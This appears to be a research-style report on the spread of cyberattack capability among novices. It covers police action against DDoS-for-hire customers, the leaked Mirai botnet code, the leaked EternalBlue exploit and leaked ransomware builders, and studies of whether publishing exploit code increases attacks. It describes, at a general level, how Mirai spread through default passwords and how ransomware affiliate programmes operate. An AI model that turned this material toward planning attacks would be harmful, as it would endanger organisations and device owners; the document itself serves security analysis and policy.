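The largest action against customers so far began on 13 April 2026. Police in 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings by email and letter, according to a Europol press release quoted in Paganini (2026), *Operation PowerOFF*. The police had seized databases with more than 3 million user accounts. They also bought adverts aimed at young people, had more than 100 web addresses removed from search results, and put warnings on the blockchains that customers use to pay.

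Many of the 3 million accounts are probably duplicates or were never used, and registering alone isn't an offence in the UK. The 75,000 people who received warnings are a better minimum count of identifiable users, although some of them may never have launched an attack.

It's too early to tell how well the warnings worked, and reports on the trend conflict. In September, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reported fewer but more intense attacks and gave the police some of the credit. A month later, *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported growth, with for-hire services among the causes. Both could be accurate, because security companies count different attacks on different customers.

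The booter NightmareStresser lost a domain to the US authorities in 2022 but was still operating when they seized more in September 2026. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports that by then it had over 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999. Greig mentions hundreds of attacks, while Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, gives hundreds of thousands. The larger number is much more plausible for a service with half a million users. Novices are unlikely to spend €19,999, so the most expensive plans were probably for resellers or professionals.

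### Why warnings work, and on whom

Collier and colleagues doubt that customers weigh up the risk of prison. They think the trade depended on a widespread belief that booting is harmless and more or less legal, which operators encouraged by calling their services "stress testing". If they are right, warnings work by correcting that belief and should become less effective as more people learn the law. Vu and colleagues found that the belief had become much less common on HackForums by 2023, so fewer people may have learned something new from the 2026 adverts than from those of 2018.

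Many customers also give up easily. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Switching was a small obstacle by the standards of other crimes, but these customers were not earning anything from their attacks, and a brief advantage in a video game is not worth much effort. Three quarters of the network addresses that reached the warning page in 2022 and 2023 connected to only one seized booter.

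The National Crime Agency tried to exploit this lack of commitment by setting up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, more per site than the real booters that had lost their domains, although interest faded after about a week. The agency's larger aim was to make customers suspect that any new booter might belong to the police.

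A committed criminal would already know all of this. Someone who spreads ransomware knows that it is illegal, expects to be paid and has probably hidden their name from the police, who then can't send them a letter. Similarly, Collier and colleagues cite a study by Ladegaard in which sales on online drug markets appeared to rise after widely reported court sentences. The second wave of booter seizures may be another example. Visits to the booters that had survived the first wave fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks, which Vu and colleagues attribute to a smaller and more committed group of users.

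Commitment may matter more than skill in denial-of-service attacks. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that attacks government and company websites, recruited followers who were not necessarily skilled. About 4,000 of them downloaded a program that let their computers join the attacks, according to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. These followers needed as little expertise as a booter's customers, but they had a political cause. In July 2025 police disrupted more than 100 of the network's servers and told over 1,000 supporters that they could face prosecution. Attacks declined at first, but the network quickly recovered, according to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026).

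That example isn't a clean test of warnings, because NoName057(16) also had hundreds of its own servers and could have resumed its attacks without the help of anyone who was warned. To find out whether warnings work on committed attackers, the police would have to warn some of the supporters they identified, leave others alone and compare what the two groups did next. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.

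## Leaked attack code: Mirai, EternalBlue and ransomware builders

Police can seize a booter's domain, servers and customer list, but they can't recall code that thousands of people have copied. Between 2016 and 2022, several pieces of strong attack code that a few people had kept private became free to download. They included the program behind the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked machines), an American spy agency's exploit, EternalBlue, and the software two criminal gangs used to produce their ransomware.

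### How Mirai worked

Mirai hijacked home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders and used them for denial-of-service attacks. Each infected device searched the Internet at random for others that accepted remote logins, then tried a few entries from a list of 62 common usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings. If one worked, the device sent the login to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the target. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the botnet could reinfect it within minutes.

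*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai's growth by monitoring 4.7 million Internet addresses for its searches for new devices to infect, which were recognisable by a quirk. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, in August 2016, and held 200,000 to 300,000 in September. At first it doubled about every 75 minutes, more slowly than the Blaster worm, which doubled every nine minutes.

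Mirai's three creators were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. They were not novices, since they had written the program and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, also looked for undisclosed vulnerabilities. They made money by attacking Minecraft servers and then selling the owners protection, and by renting parts of the botnet to other criminals.

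On 30 September 2016 one of them, Paras Jha, posted the source code on the forum HackForums. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) quotes his announcement, in which he said that the botnet had shrunk from 380,000 devices to about 300,000 because internet providers were cleaning up. Krebs suspected a different motive, since finding the code on a suspect's computer would prove much less once everybody had it.

### More operators, the same devices

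The usual figures for the effect of the release come from the network operator Level 3, which found 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 by mid-October. Karas (2016), in *Hacked DVRs Surge To 400,000*, quotes Level 3 as saying that new Mirai botnets had gathered the additional 280,000.

That probably overstates the growth. Level 3 counted the addresses that contacted control servers it knew about, as Computerworld explains, so its total would also rise whenever it discovered another server. If Jha's figure of 380,000 was accurate, Level 3 had been missing over 40% of the botnet. Home devices also change addresses, so a count over several days can include the same camera twice. Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the devices searching for victims at the start of each hour. Apart from a brief peak in late November, their count did not double.

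The new operators competed for a limited supply of badly secured devices. SecurityWeek's *Mirai Increasingly Used for DDoS Attacks After Source Code Leak* reported that nearly a quarter of the devices infected with Mirai had also been infected with BASHLITE, an older program of the same kind. Mirai removed rival programs from a device and closed the route they had used to get in. Operators also attacked each other directly. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted Mirai's control servers into 93 groups by the commands they sent, and 26 of these groups had been attacked with Mirai.

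Suppose 300,000 devices are vulnerable and the number of botnet operators rises from one to 30. The average botnet shrinks from 300,000 devices to 10,000, and the total capacity to attack stays the same. More people can now choose a target, but most of them can only disrupt a small one.

The real botnets were much less equal in size than that. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They estimated the botnets' sizes from how often devices at one large American internet provider looked up the servers' names.

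| Botnet | Peak lookups in a day | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 6 | 61,440 | Attack on Dyn |
| Cluster 1 (the original) | 58,335 | Attacks on Krebs's website and the hosting company OVH |
| Cluster 2 | 36,378 | Attacks on a Liberian phone company |
| Cluster 13 | 9,657 | Nothing notable |
| Cluster 7 | 9,467 | Searching for vulnerable routers |

Mirai probably had fewer than 33 operators. Bursztein (2017) notes in *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet* that some clusters attacked the same victims, which suggests that one person ran several clusters. He also found that very few variants grew large enough to take down major websites.

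The botnets built from BASHLITE, whose code leaked in early 2015, had been even more uneven in size. Black Lotus Labs' *Attack of Things!* (2016) reports that Level 3 was tracking more than 200 BASHLITE control servers. In July 2016 the median server controlled 74 devices and the largest nearly 120,000. Most victims were home users, and half of the attacks lasted little more than two minutes.

Some of the small operators look like beginners. Soon after the Mirai release, Imperva's *Breaking Down Mirai* described weak attacks from small numbers of addresses, which the company thought were new users experimenting. F5, another security company, mentions a 13-year-old who bragged about building several botnets of this kind.

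Infections peaked at 600,000 in November because one variant had added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, many of them in Europe. The number of operators had little to do with the peak. Internet providers then patched the routers. By the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 infected devices were left, partly because some networks had cleaned up thoroughly. One Colombian provider went from about 39,000 infections to fewer than 1,000.

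From late September to the end of February, Akamai recorded 15,194 attacks by Mirai botnets, or about 98 a day. Webstresser, a single booter, later launched about 3,100 a day. Akamai missed some attacks because it could watch only the control servers it had found, and Mirai's attacks were often much larger. Still, the 30-fold difference suggests that ordinary customers found the free code less attractive than a cheap service. A person who only wanted to disconnect an opponent had little reason to build and defend a botnet. Some Mirai operators apparently served these customers by running booters.

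### Dyn and Liberia

The best-known Mirai attack hit far more people than the attackers seem to have intended. On 21 October 2016, a minor and several accomplices tried to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline. They flooded Dyn with traffic, a company that helped browsers find the servers of Sony and many other businesses. Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix became unreachable or unreliable for several hours. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* reports Sony's estimate that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, but gives no total for everyone else.

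The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest in the table, yet Antonakakis and colleagues found no sign that its operators had developed the code. Another botnet, whose operators kept adding passwords, ranked only 19th out of 33. So improving the program was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. But Dyn's attackers weren't necessarily novices, since several sources told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that the person mainly responsible for the attack was also the main programmer of Satori, a later botnet.

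Daniel Kaye, a British hacker in his late twenties, ran the botnet that attacked the Liberian phone company Lonestar. He started in October 2015 with rented botnets and booters, according to Computer Weekly, and moved to his own Mirai botnet after the code leaked. Kaye received $10,000 for the attacks, which were funded with a competitor's money. Lonestar suffered 616 attacks, more than any other Mirai victim in the study.

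Lonestar's annual revenue fell by tens of millions of dollars from more than $80 million, according to a statement quoted by Citi Newsroom, though some of that decline may have had other causes. Press reports that Kaye took all of Liberia offline were probably exaggerated, since Bursztein found that a drop in the country's traffic coincided with a public holiday. The case is still decent evidence that leaked code helped Kaye, who already sold attacks for a living, do more than he could with rented tools.

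Kaye also caused the November peak. He wanted to add Deutsche Telekom's routers to his botnet unnoticed, but his faulty software crashed them. Press reports gave 900,000 affected routers, while Citi Newsroom's account of his conviction in Germany mentions more than 124,000 customers. A more careful programmer might have done less damage.

### Ten years of descendants

Later operators reduced the competition by finding different devices to infect. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, measured Hajime and Mozi, two descendants of Mirai, for more than eight months and found that only 0.8% of their addresses overlapped. Hajime used ten vulnerabilities and Mozi 15, with four in common. The researchers speculate that the operators were avoiding each other. Finding and using a less contested flaw takes more skill than running the original password list,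 so the advantage the leak gave novices probably shrank as other operators took the easy devices.

By 2025 Mirai's leading descendant, the Aisuru botnet, reportedly had three operators, who divided up the programming, the search for new vulnerabilities and the sales. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) estimates that the botnet had about 300,000 devices, roughly as many as the original Mirai. But in a test in October 2025, its operators produced a flood of 29.6 terabits per second, about 48 times the one that hit Krebs's website in 2016. They may have combined several botnets for the test, and home connections had also become much faster. A specialist who protects game servers said that withstanding such attacks now required spending at least a million dollars a month on network capacity.

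Arrests have had limited effect on this trade because the vulnerable devices stay online. After American authorities shut down Rapper Bot, a rival of Aisuru, in August 2025, the remaining botnets took over its devices. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted Aisuru and three other botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the four had issued over 316,000 attack commands, and some victims reported losses in the tens of thousands of dollars.

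In August 2026, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another botnet built on the Mirai framework. *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (The Hacker News, 2026) suggests that denial-of-service attacks were still increasing, although Cloudflare's count covers attacks from every source.

### EternalBlue

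The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA had warned the company. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other stolen NSA tools. EternalBlue was therefore no longer a zero-day when it became public, but many organisations had not yet installed the patch.

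The leak included a control program, similar in purpose to Metasploit, that made the exploit fairly easy to run. Within two weeks, scans had found one of the NSA's backdoors on anywhere from tens of thousands to more than 400,000 machines, though Microsoft doubted these numbers. Some of the intruders were presumably amateurs, but nobody seems to have traced a large loss to an amateur.

Criminals used EternalBlue quietly at first. By early May, one group was spreading Adylkuzz, a program that used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. Like Mirai, it blocked other malware from getting in the same way, so it may have protected some machines from later EternalBlue attacks. Proofpoint later found that Smominru, a similar operation, had infected more than 526,000 Windows machines and earned up to $3.6 million, or about $7 per machine.

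Two worms did far more damage.

| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Time since the patch | 59 days | 105 days |
| Attributed by the US and UK to | North Korea | The Russian military |
| First route in | Unpatched machines, over the Internet | A hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software |
| Estimated global loss | $4 billion to $8 billion | About $10 billion |
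| Some documented losses | £92 million for England's health service | About $2.3 billion for six large companies |

The attackers behind WannaCry had used earlier versions without EternalBlue, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Symantec found those versions in only about half a dozen organisations between February and April 2017. The May version added EternalBlue and automatic spreading, and reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two additions, but the spreading depended on the exploit.

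WannaCry was otherwise poorly made. The attackers had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and they had left in a check for an unregistered web address. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered that address on the first day and stopped most of the spread. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

The estimates of WannaCry's global cost come mainly from companies that model risk, and they look high. An estimate of $4 billion works out to about $13,000 for each of 300,000 infected machines, and even $3,000 per machine seemed implausible for Blaster. WannaCry should have cost more per infection than Blaster, because it locked files and many organisations shut down healthy computers as a precaution. The British government's better-documented figures for the health service are £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support and repairs. Hospitals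 and clinics also cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

NotPetya's total is somewhat more credible. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed the $10 billion estimate to Wired, though it is still a rough figure with no published calculation. Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser together reported around $2.3 billion in losses, so a total of several billion is very likely. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but gave victims no workable way to recover their files, and its purpose was evidently to destroy data in Ukraine. It spread to other countries through multinational companies with Ukrainian offices.

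States were therefore behind the costliest known uses of this public exploit, and a patch for the flaw was already available. Patching a machine did not fully protect it, however. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter patched ones, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company.

WannaCry is more worrying than NotPetya where novices are concerned. NotPetya's developers had to break into a software company and take over its updates, which few amateurs could do. WannaCry's developers attached a published exploit to existing ransomware and made some basic mistakes. Whoever wrote Blaster had done something comparable in 2003, apparently without a government's help. A moderately capable individual might have caused the WannaCry outbreak, although someone who couldn't program and could only configure a finished tool probably couldn't have.

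### Ransomware builders

Most large ransomware gangs run affiliate programmes. The gang supplies the software that locks files, a website for publishing stolen data, a chat system for negotiations and a way to collect payments. Affiliates carry out the attacks and split the ransom with the gang. At LockBit, which was the largest programme for several years, affiliates kept 80%.

A builder is the part of this package that produces the ransomware. The user chooses some settings, such as the wording of the ransom note, and the builder creates one program to lock the victim's files and another to unlock them. The Babuk gang's builder leaked in June 2021, and the full source code of its ransomware followed in September. LockBit's builder leaked a year later, apparently after a quarrel with a developer.

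People began using both almost immediately. Between mid-2022 and mid-2023, the security company SentinelOne found ten ransomware families that used Babuk's code for attacking VMware servers. Kaspersky examined 396 LockBit samples in 2023 and attributed 312 of them to leaked builders. Most of these had the default settings or only small changes, which Kaspersky put down to haste or laziness. The number of samples is a poor measure of the number of attacks, because one attack can produce several samples and some come from people testing the builder.

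Nobody seems to have published a full count of attacks with leaked builders. The incident-response company Coveware attributed about a tenth of its cases in the second quarter of 2024 to attackers who belonged to no gang. Not all of them would have used leaked code, and small victims rarely hire such a company, so the true share of attacks with leaked builders could be higher or lower than a tenth.

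The known demands vary enormously.

| Attacker | Leaked code | Ransom demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, June 2021 | Babuk builder | About $210 |
| Tortilla, late 2021 | Babuk source code | $10,000 |
| Brain Cipher, June 2024 | LockBit builder | $8 million |

The original Babuk gang had asked for hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The person who asked for $210 had essentially the same program, so the difference in price must come from the victims and everything else an attack requires. Tortilla's operator used one key for all victims. After Dutch police arrested a suspect and recovered the key, researchers could unlock every victim's files, much as antivirus companies could deal quickly with viruses from a construction kit.

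LockBit's affiliates did much better as a group. American prosecutors put its income at about $500 million or more from over 2,500 victims, which averages roughly $200,000 per victim, including those who never paid. But even with the gang's full support, many affiliates earned nothing. After police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, the National Crime Agency worked out what had become of 194 of them:

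- 75 never negotiated with a victim.
- 39 negotiated but apparently never received a ransom.
- 80 received at least one payment.

So about 59% seem to have made no money from LockBit. Some may have joined only recently, and a few may have been researchers or police. Still, all 194 had access to working ransomware, so a lack of ransomware can't have been the main obstacle for those who failed.

An affiliate still has to break into a company's network or buy access from someone who has. The affiliate must then take control of enough machines to stop the business, deal with its backups, usually steal data, and judge how much the victim can pay. Someone with only a leaked builder has to do all of this and also negotiate, collect and launder the ransom without the gang's systems. They also lack the gang's reputation. A victim may believe that LockBit will hand over a working key because it has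 done so before, but has little reason to trust an unknown attacker.

An experienced affiliate can manage without most of that support, so a leaked builder is more useful to them than to a novice. They can keep the 20% that would otherwise go to the gang, and police can't disable the builder by raiding the gang. The operation against LockBit cut active affiliates from 194 to 69 within about three months, by the National Crime Agency's count, but it couldn't remove the copies of the builder already in circulation.

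Brain Cipher used one of those copies four months after the raid. Its attack on an Indonesian national data centre disrupted more than 200 government bodies and caused long queues at airport immigration desks. The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom, and after about two weeks the attackers apologised and released the key for free. Their skill level is unknown. The damage was widespread because many agencies depended on one data centre, and officials admitted that only about 2% of its data had a backup.

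## Publishing vulnerabilities and exploit code

EternalBlue became public because somebody stole it, but security researchers also publish exploits on purpose. Since the 1990s they have argued over whether this helps attackers or defenders more, and a few studies have tried to answer the question with data.

### The case for publishing, and the deadline compromise

The security engineer Brian Martin distinguished three levels of detail in USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000). A vague warning, typical of CERT's advisories, often leaves administrators unable to fix the problem themselves. A full technical description usually gives them enough information to do so. Working exploit code also puts pressure on the vendor, because thousands of its customers stay exposed until it reacts. Supporters of full disclosure thought this pressure was necessary because vendors had a poor record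 of dealing with flaws.

Attackers may also know about a flaw before it is published. Martin compared unpublished exploits to currency among hackers and wrote that some circulated for up to a year before becoming public. Their owners avoided defacing websites because a visible attack might lead somebody to the flaw.

Critics reply that anyone can run published code, while a patch protects only the people who install it. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, even questioned whether people should look for flaws. His data couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If a program has that many flaws, fixing one barely reduces an attacker's options, but announcing it endangers everyone who hasn't patched.

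The claim about pressure on vendors has some support. Ashish Arora and three colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus in a 2005 study, which they published in a journal in 2010. They concluded that early disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner, according to a summary in Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* Vendors also patched flaws faster when CERT/CC disclosed them, but CERT/CC may have concentrated on serious flaws, which vendors would have hurried to fix anyway.

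Arora and two co-authors had also modelled the choice mathematically in 2004, and found that a deadline works better than either secrecy or instant publication, because it gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason to finish it. CERT/CC had already adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. Project Zero later added 30 days so that users could install a patch before it published the full details. Security companies also began paying researchers for their findings, up to $10,000 each by 2013.

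Deadlines determine when the public learns of a flaw, but not whether anyone should publish working exploit code once a patch exists. Withholding the code has limits, because people can learn about the flaw from the patch. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, traces this insight to BinDiff, a 2004 tool that helps locate a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch.

### Whether publication brings more attacks

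Martin worked on Attrition, a website that kept copies of defaced web pages, and used its records to look for the effect of published exploit code. He compared daily defacements in the two weeks before and the four weeks after the publication of eight exploits, released between January 1999 and August 2000, and found that defacements generally rose. The clearest case was a flaw in PHP-Nuke, a program for running news sites. The flaw let attackers post their own news items, so Martin could tell which defacements came from it.

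The other cases are weaker. Some of the increases came weeks or months late, which Martin attributed to exploit code that was hard to use at first. He also picked the eight exploits because they stood out, and defacements were growing for much of this period anyway.

His records also show people changing targets. In the summer of 2000, researchers published two easy exploits that worked mainly against Linux. Groups that had mostly defaced Windows sites began defacing Linux ones, and defacements of Windows sites fell. So part of the increase on Linux came from people who had already been attacking Windows sites. A study that counts only attacks on the newly published flaw would treat the whole increase as additional attacks.

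Arora and colleagues observed 14 honeypots for nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attacks on each. A flaw could be secret, published without a patch, or patched, and some changed groups during the year. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws.

| | Secret | Published, no patch | Patched |
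|---|---|---|---|
| Average attacks per machine per day | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Difference from patched, comparing each flaw with itself over time | −0.28 | −0.17 | 0 |

When the researchers compared each flaw with itself over time, publication added about 0.11 attacks per machine per day and the patch added another 0.17. They suggest that attackers learn from patches where to look. The first attack came 16 days after publication on average if a patch came out at the same time, and 40 days after if it didn't. The averages run in the opposite order, with patched flaws attacked least, but most of those flaws were years old and attackers tend to lose interest. In another of the researchers' models, which allows for the age of each flaw, patching a known flaw seems to reduce attacks, so it is uncertain whether patches raise or lower them.

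Their largest simple estimate, that publication adds 0.74 attacks per day, contains an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but they counted this as a rise. Correcting that and a few smaller errors reduces the estimate to about 0.27. Even this is doubtful, because attacks on both groups fell over the year, and the estimate is positive only because attacks on secret flaws fell further. Attacks on secret flaws started at 2.38 a day, with a standard error of 2.22, so one or two flaws probably drew nearly all of them.

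The study is therefore weak evidence that publication increases attacks. Arora and colleagues warn that honeypots may over-represent trivial attacks. That bias would be useful for studying novices, but they had no data on which attacks would have succeeded.

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), found that attacks came earlier under full disclosure but were no more numerous. It compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws that went through limited (that is, coordinated) disclosure, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts were collected in 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar notes on the paper. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. These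 effects were stronger when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because defenders were busy.

But the total volume of attacks "remains unaffected by full disclosure", according to the paper's abstract. An earlier version, Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slightly lower volume. The two researchers explain in LSE Business Review that attacks started sooner but also ended sooner, probably because defenders reacted faster and attackers moved on. The same volume across more firms also means fewer attacks on each, so if full disclosure raised the number of attacked firms by a fifth, the average attacked firm would see about a sixth fewer alerts.

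This result counts against the simplest worry about novices, that free information draws in more attackers and so leads to more attacks. However, flaws under limited disclosure also became public eventually, so novices could use them either way. The study compares publishing immediately with publishing later, so it can't show what would have happened if nobody had published.

The alerts may also be misleading about when attacks began, because they usually depend on signatures. If full disclosure led security companies to write signatures sooner, the alerts would start sooner even if the attacks didn't. An alert also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. These firms were probably better protected than most, because they were paying a security company to watch their networks.

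For flaws that attackers were already using in secret, publication made a large difference. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) studied 11 million computers running Symantec's software between 2008 and 2011. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws, then searched old download records for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

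"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose up to 100,000-fold.

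That figure is the maximum, and the starting numbers were tiny. Part of the evidence is a count of malware variants, which rose by 183 to 85,000 a day depending on the flaw. Criminals can turn one program into thousands of variants by repackaging it. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase, and they are probably right, but counting variants still doesn't measure attacks. The method also favours exploits that became popular later, because it starts from files that an antivirus program eventually recognised. It missed about eight known zero-days a year.

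The increase also doesn't show how many people were attacking. Exploit kits were spreading in those years, and a kit author who added a new exploit could supply it to hundreds of customers within a day. Still, the pattern fits the cycle Lipson described, in which novices follow a few skilled intruders.

This is compatible with Mitra and Ransbotham's result. Publication may set off a wave of attacks on a flaw whether it comes early or late, so publishing earlier would make the attacks start sooner without adding many more.

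### Does published code cause attacks?

A novice can do little with a description of a flaw, so working exploit code should help novices more. The best-known figures on published exploit code come from *Prioritization to Prediction*, a 2021 report by the Cyentia Institute. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned the report. It covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with data from about 500 organisations and the security company Fortinet.

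| Share of all flaws | Attacks recorded | No attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| No public code | 2.4% | 91.1% |

Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public exploit code, compared with about 2.6% of the others. Among attacked flaws, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much activity on average, across six times as many organisations. Those with code accounted for about a third of the attacked flaws but roughly nine tenths of the attacks. Jay Jacobs of Cyentia concluded that sharing exploit code "benefits attackers more than defenders", as quoted in Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

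But researchers and criminals tend to like the same flaws, because a flaw in software that millions of people use brings a researcher more attention and a criminal more victims. In the following invented example, criminals attack 300 flaws, and published exploit code has no effect on the number of attacks.

| | Flaws in popular software | Flaws in obscure software | Average attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
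| Attacks on each flaw | 10,000 | 100 | |
| Flaws with public code | 80 | 20 | 8,020 |
| Flaws without public code | 10 | 190 | 595 |

Flaws with public exploit code draw more than 13 times as many attacks as other flaws, purely because researchers wrote code for the popular software. The code itself surely has some effect, but a ratio of 15 can't show how much.

The Cyentia Institute repeated the comparison using only flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, to exclude flaws that attackers can use without any code. The ratio rose to nearly 30. This restriction also makes the two groups more alike in severity, but the affected software can still differ in popularity. A flaw like this in Windows is far more attractive to attackers than one in a rare brand of router.

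The report's other well-known result is that attacks come 98 days earlier on average when exploit code appears before the patch. An earlier edition put the figure at 47 days. Cyentia attributes the difference partly to the data covering a longer period and advises readers not to dwell on the exact number.

A bigger problem is that the report counts days from the patch's release. Suppose researchers publish code for two flaws on 1 March, and attackers start using both on 1 May. One vendor released its patch on 1 February and the other on 1 April. Measured from the patch, attacks on the first flaw began after 89 days and attacks on the second after 30. Attackers appear to have exploited the second flaw two months sooner, but only because its vendor took longer to release a patch. Vendors are especially likely to have been slow when the code came out before the patch, so the counting method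 probably accounts for some of the 98 days.

Cyentia says it ruled out all other explanations for the shift, but it tested only two. It found that when code came first, users took longer to install patches (63 days on average in the first year, against 53 otherwise) and detection signatures came out later. It didn't test whether researchers and criminals simply choose the same flaws. Cyentia also treats the slower installation as evidence that early code doesn't speed up the release of patches. But vendors release patches and users install them, so the result doesn't contradict Arora's finding about vendors.

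The order of events is a better test, because publishing code can't cause an earlier attack. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, rented about 300 cloud servers at a time from Amazon and replaced each one after about ten minutes. Over two years, the servers received traffic at 5 million IP addresses and recorded attacks on 63 newly published flaws. Exploit code was public before the first attack in only 39% of cases, so somebody could attack most of these flaws without waiting for published code.

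Both dates are uncertain. The servers may have missed earlier attacks elsewhere, in which case code came first even less often than the figure suggests. But researchers may have published code that the team's sources didn't cover, so the figure could also be too low. Code that comes out after the first attack can still lead to many more attacks. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier saw bursts of attacks around the release of Metasploit modules, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

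Attacks on the 63 flaws rose sharply right after publication, then continued for months or years. Pauley and colleagues found that detection rules were available before the first attack for only 56% of the flaws, but that 95% of the attack traffic came after a rule for the flaw was available. A defender who installed every rule immediately could therefore have blocked most attempts, though few defenders act that quickly.

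Only about 3,600 of the 15 million addresses that contacted the servers tried to exploit any of these new flaws. Most of the others were probably trying older flaws or guessing passwords. The servers would not have recorded anyone who attacked only home routers or a chosen company, but there is little sign that many novices rush to use each new exploit.

### Why the time to exploit seems to collapse

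By 2026 the argument had shifted to how quickly attackers exploit flaws. The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, charts the time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation. The table shows the site's medians, as reported by Resilient Cyber, beside a series from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports the Mandiant series, which counts from the release of the patch, so a negative number means that attacks began before the patch was released.

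| Year | Zero Day Clock | Mandiant and Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days | 63 days (2018–19) |
| 2021 | 84 days | 32 days (2021–22) |
| 2023 | 6 days | 5 days |
| 2024 | 4 hours | −1 day |
| 2025 | Before publication | About −7 days |

The two series roughly agree about recent years but differ twelvefold about 2018, so the sharpest part of the fall the Clock shows depends on its oldest figures. Those figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42% of the exploited flaws from 2008 to 2011 had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. The Blaster worm appeared 26 days after Microsoft's patch in 2003. In 2000, the editor of Martin's article noted that intruders had broken into his home computers within two hours of an exploit's publication.

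Martin, writing under his hacker name, Jericho (2026), points out in *Zero Day Clock* that hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018, which probably explains what went wrong. VulnCheck, which supplies much of the Clock's data, was founded in 2021. If attackers used a flaw within a week in 2018 but nobody recorded it until a new attack in 2021, the flaw would seem to have taken three years to exploit.

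Recent flaws have the opposite problem, because not enough time has passed for late attacks on them to happen. Suppose attackers never change their behaviour and, out of every 100 flaws they eventually use, they attack 30 on or before publication, 15 in the following month, 10 in the rest of the first year, 20 in the next two years and 25 after that. A chart of these attacks would still look different depending on when somebody drew it.

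| Time since publication | Attacked flaws so far | Share attacked on or before publication | Median first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 30% | 1 to 12 months after publication |
| 3 years | 75 | 40% | Within a month after publication |
| 1 year | 55 | 55% | On or before publication |
| 1 month | 45 | 67% | On or before publication |

A chart of flaws ordered from oldest to newest would show the time to exploit falling sharply, even though nothing had changed.

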